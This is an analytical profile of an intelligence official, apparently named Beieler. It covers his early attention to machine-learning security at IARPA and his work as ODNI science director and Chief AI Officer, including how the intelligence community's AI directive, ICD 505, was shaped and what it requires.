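ARLIS's claim that Beieler was crucial to this field is about his time at IARPA, so his later work as Chief AI Officer is not evidence for it.

The best argument for SAILS is that Beieler was early. IARPA published the draft in 2018, when relatively few government programs addressed such attacks, and Dixon said the following spring that IARPA had not seen much research in these areas. A program can also draw attention to a problem without being funded. IARPA later helped fund research on membership inference in language models, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, but through a different program, HIATUS. There is no sign that SAILS led to that work.

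Other people have at least as good a claim. Alstott managed TrojAI, which ran for years and produced public datasets and a long final report. ODNI also sponsored a National Academies workshop on attacks against machine learning, which opened the same day IARPA posted the SAILS draft. The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2019) lists David Isaacson as ODNI's speaker and does not mention Beieler, though he could have attended or helped without being listed. Timothy McKinnon presented BENGAL, a new IARPA program on the vulnerabilities of large language models, in *BENGAL Program Overview* (2023).

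"Crucial" is therefore too strong for what is publicly known. Beieler was one of several officials who took up AI security early, and his main contribution at IARPA, BETTER, was not about AI security. Former colleagues may know of internal work that would justify more praise, but ARLIS does not describe any.

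## Science director and Chief AI Officer at ODNI, and the move to Maryland

Beieler held two posts at ODNI headquarters, which overlapped for part of 2024. As director of science and technology, he advised the Director of National Intelligence on all kinds of research and chaired the National Intelligence Science and Technology Committee. As Chief AI Officer, he chaired a council of AI chiefs from the intelligence community's 18 organizations.

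### Advising on science and technology

According to ARLIS, Beieler represented the director on scientific matters and helped write a long-term strategy for scientific advances in intelligence. The University of Maryland adds that he led work on AI, high-performance computing and microelectronics, and on ways to buy new technology. He had designed individual programs such as BETTER at IARPA, but now he gave guidance on science and technology across the intelligence community.

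Secrecy makes this work harder because companies and professors cannot offer to solve problems they are not allowed to read about. Speaking in St. Louis, Beieler said ODNI was creating an "investment landscape" that would show the community's needs at a lower level of classification than before. He hoped it would lead to partnerships with universities, companies and other parts of government, according to Defense Daily's *ODNI Plans New Investment Plan To Reach Wider Audience, S&T Chief Says*. The document was still being planned when he described it, and it might still have been classified, so it would not necessarily have helped researchers without a security clearance.

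In 2024, during a panel at the South by Southwest festival, ODNI signed an agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Both wanted to get new tools for gathering and analyzing intelligence into use faster. Beieler said that working with industry meant "more than just buying the widget" (ClearanceJobs, 2024), and that the intelligence community was revising its procurement rules so it could move quickly with small companies as well as large ones.

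### Did the White House order cover intelligence agencies?

On 28 March 2024, a week before Beieler confirmed his AI appointment, Shalanda Young, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), ordered federal agencies to name chief AI officers. Her order, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), exempted the intelligence community from some duties, such as publishing a yearly inventory of AI uses, but not from naming an officer. The legal definition of an agency includes departments and other establishments in the executive branch, so ODNI and the CIA presumably had to comply. A single officer for the whole Defense Department would apparently have been enough to cover the NSA.

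The memorandum also limited the officer's powers, because Young excluded AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work. Some members of the public who commented on the draft had feared that an agency could use this exclusion to shield a system with only a trivial security purpose, and others had wanted no exemption at all for the Defense Department or the intelligence community. In its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB replied that it could not remove the exclusion because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum. Intelligence agencies therefore had to appoint AI chiefs, but most of the rules that an AI chief would enforce in a civilian agency did not apply to the intelligence agencies'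 most important systems.

Young also did not create an AI chief for the whole intelligence community, or a council of its 18 members. The legal basis for community-wide rules came from Congress. The Washington Times reported in May 2024 that a defense law signed the previous December required the community to set minimum guidelines for the performance of AI models and to track how much agencies depended on them. The law also required documentation of training data and of tools bought from outside suppliers. It is probably one reason Beieler's council was already meeting in February. Biden's executive order is likely another, because agencies had known since the autumn that they would have to name AI chiefs.

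### ODNI's officer or the intelligence community's?

News reports disagreed about what Beieler had been put in charge of. Federal News Network called him the chief AI officer at ODNI, while an ODNI spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that he was the intelligence community's first chief AI officer. Both descriptions are defensible because there are two jobs: overseeing AI inside ODNI, which has its own staff and systems, and coordinating AI across the community's 18 organizations, including ODNI.

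ODNI later formally separated the two jobs. Under its 2025 directive on AI, the Director of National Intelligence names a Chief AI Officer for the community, and the head of each organization names one for that organization. An undated biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation lists Shari Rozen as ODNI's Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which suggests that different people can hold the two posts. Beieler may have held both in April 2024. "The intelligence community's Chief AI Officer" is still the better title for him, because the duties his biographers list, chairing the council and overseeing AI investments, were community-wide.

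Beieler's council was only for intelligence organizations, and its members pronounced the abbreviation "chow." A separate, government-wide council has the same name. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* describes that council as a group of AI chiefs from federal agencies, led by the Federal Chief AI Officer, with a representative from ODNI.

### What he said about the council's work

In an April 2024 speech to the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, Beieler traced the intelligence community's AI work to 2018, when Sue Gordon, then ODNI's second-ranking official, began an initiative called Augmenting Intelligence using Machines. He said the main change since then was that AI now had a governing body, a council that covered policy, technical standards, responsible use and relations with industry. ODNI was also hiring a group chief for AI.

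Beieler told The Washington Times in August 2024 that the council writing the rules had grown out of a gathering of machine learning specialists in the spy agencies more than five years earlier. He had helped turn that network into an official body.

In an April interview with Federal News Network, which ExecutiveGov summarized, Beieler also said the council was working on two documents. One was a directive on how agencies should deploy AI, including the privacy and civil liberties protections they must consider when developing algorithms. The other was an updated AI strategy, and he wanted it to give the community "one consolidated viewpoint" on what mattered.

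Much of the speech was about staff. The agencies compete for a small pool of scientists and engineers and often hire them away from one another, so he wanted to train existing employees as well as recruit. He thought analysts should learn how their AI tools fail, and he encouraged people with social science and liberal arts degrees to apply.

On 8 May, at an AI exposition in Washington run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, he said the directive would begin at a "very high level." ODNI did not want to be "dictatorial", he said, because officials were "still figuring a lot of this stuff out." Until then, agencies had set their own limits, guided by ethical principles from 2020 that included general advice such as respecting the law. A detailed rule written in 2024 could soon have been out of date, but a general one leaves each agency more room to decide what counts as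 compliance.

### The Turing test and the problem of measuring models

The Washington Times began an interview with Beieler on 25 July 2024 by reporting that the intelligence community needed a better way to tell people from machines, which a judge tries to do in the Turing test by exchanging written messages with one of each. Beieler's quoted remarks, however, were mostly about how to find out what a model can do.

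Beieler said AI seemed to have "blown past" the Turing test "quietly", although he didn't think anyone believed that computers were sentient. Turing proposed the test to address whether machines can think, not whether they can feel, so it is a little unfair to say the test is not much use because nobody believes the machines that pass it are sentient.

Apart from the question of sentience, Beieler said the intelligence community lacked a "good, consistent way of measuring the performance of models across the board." One model might be good at writing code but poor at answering questions, and another might be the reverse. The newspaper gave the similar example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored in the 88th percentile on the law school admission test, up from the 40th for its predecessor, but did about the same as its predecessor on a graduate school writing test. An agency choosing a model to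 summarize intercepted messages needs to know how often the model omits or invents information, and it can learn very little about that from how convincingly the model imitates human conversation. Beieler wanted much more research on evaluation so that the community could decide which models to use and which to adapt.

Speaking of the models of mid-2024, he also said that nobody was close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all kinds of tasks as well as people. The article paired this with Elon Musk's prediction that April that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Beieler's confidence is hard to justify, because he thought it was difficult even to measure whether anyone had built such a system.

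He saw AI as more of an opportunity than a threat for the intelligence community. The dangers he mentioned included false answers from models, and adversaries' interest in combining AI with biotechnology and agriculture.

### His case that the United States was ahead

In the August interview, Beieler argued that the United States led the world in AI. He credited its research laboratories, universities and ability to attract talent from abroad, noting that many leading people at OpenAI and Anthropic had come from other countries. He also credited government spending, which he called "very important risk capital." But he warned against complacency, because a country can lose an advantage in software to a rival much faster than one in manufacturing.

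Beieler argued that censorship holds back AI research in authoritarian countries, because researchers there have to make sure a model never produces anything that offends the government. This is a difficult technical problem and takes time away from other work. The Washington Times pointed out that many Americans suspected their own technology companies of political filtering. That week, Google and Meta had blamed technical errors after their systems left former President Donald Trump out of search results and restricted his image. American companies also spend effort controlling what their models produce, so the advantage Beieler described is probably smaller than he implied, though a company that upsets its users faces much milder consequences than a researcher who upsets a dictatorship.

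### The directive on AI

ODNI did issue the directive, as Intelligence Community Directive 505. Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended and almost four months after Beieler was due to start in Maryland. It also implements the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the separate national security memorandum that OMB had been waiting for. The White House issued that memorandum on 24 October 2024, after Beieler's planned departure, so other people must have written at least some of the final directive.

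Even so, the text of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) closely matches what he had described in interviews:

| What Beieler described in 2024 | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Ethical use | Each organization must follow the community's AI ethics guidance, and unlawful discriminatory bias is prohibited |
| Testing | Each organization must have a process for approving an AI system for a particular use |
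| Monitoring after deployment | Each organization must keep testing its AI for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals it chooses |
| Documentation | Each organization must enter its models in a registry that the rest of the community can search, with some exceptions for secrecy |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Each organization must assess the impact of its AI, set up safeguards and let people report misuse, anonymously when appropriate |

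Intelligence officers remain responsible for any analysis they produce with AI, and they must be able to reject its recommendations. When AI has produced or substantially influenced a piece of data, the organization must tell the recipient, for example with a watermark, unless there is a security reason not to. An organization must give at least 30 days' notice of any planned change to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another organization's work.

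The rules on classified data address a problem similar to the one behind SAILS, that a model can reveal its training data. For example, an analyst might use a model trained on Top Secret reports to summarize a newspaper article. If the agency's AI chief decides that the model could reasonably reveal those reports, the summary is Top Secret by default, even though the article is public. Existing classification guidance may allow a lower marking. Without that exception, a model trained on a mixture of secrets would be almost useless for producing anything the agency wanted to share widely.

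Agencies keep a lot of discretion. They decide how often to test their systems, and they carry out their own audits. They can also waive the minimum safety practices, provided they tell the community's Chief AI Officer within three days. The officer passes each waiver to ODNI's civil liberties office, but neither has to approve it first. This discretion fits Beieler's wish not to be dictatorial, and it suits a community where a small State Department bureau and the NSA use AI very differently. But it also lets an agency in a hurry waive a safeguard and report it afterward.

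Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that officers use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, but its risk management rules do. Haines left the Chief AI Officer to write separate rules later on using AI to analyze information about Americans, and on training it with personal data, commercially available data or copyrighted work. Privacy advocates already worried that agencies were buying data they could not lawfully collect themselves, so the strength of the protections depends heavily on those later rules.

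### What survived the change of administration

Beieler had expected the directive to outlast the 2024 election, and so far it has. The directive's January version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility a role in preventing bias. The Trump administration's amendment removed that role but left the rest largely intact, including the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes it as number 505.

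Young's memorandum was in force for about a year before her successor, Vought, replaced it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). The new memorandum still required agencies to have chief AI officers and again excluded national security systems, but it put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and removing bureaucratic obstacles.

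Beieler's AI post and his council also still exist. Allison Curran is now the community's Chief AI Officer, and ODNI lists her as chair of both the AI council and the science and technology committee, the two bodies Beieler led. It is unclear who held the AI post between Beieler and Curran. Curran is also a deputy director of national intelligence. ODNI's (2025) organization chart from May showed that post separately from the assistant director for science and technology. The AI job is thus still an additional duty for a senior official, as it was for Beieler.

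The rules may change again. *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (Defense One, 2026) reported in March 2026 that ODNI was writing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes. That October, the current director, Jay Clayton, also became the White House's AI czar (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). If the council still reports directly to the director, as it did under Haines, it now reports to the person who also leads the administration's discussions of domestic AI policy.

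### Running ARLIS

The directive was still unfinished when the University of Maryland announced in June 2024 that Beieler would run ARLIS. The laboratory had lacked a permanent head since at least August 2023, when Craig Lawrence became interim executive director. Lawrence stayed on as Beieler's deputy. ARLIS received its $500 million contract a month before the announcement, so the contract is not evidence of Beieler's success in the job.

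The laboratory suits his background. Its founders intended it for long-term work on AI, information engineering and "human systems", and it combines research on behavior, culture and language with new technology. One question for a laboratory like this is when an analyst should trust a machine's recommendation, which involves both software and people. Beieler had made a similar point in his April speech, when he called the intelligence community "a human organization" and said it needed to combine technical knowledge with other kinds.

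As executive director of ARLIS, Beieler leads research for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on AI, quantum computing, cooperation between people and machines, and social and behavioral science. ARLIS has divisions for advanced computing, operations and information, and intelligent human-machine systems, as well as an institute for applications of quantum technology. Other managers oversee particular missions, including counterintelligence and human performance. ARLIS reports to the university's Division of Research. Beieler can give agencies research and advice on AI, but he no longer helps set their rules.
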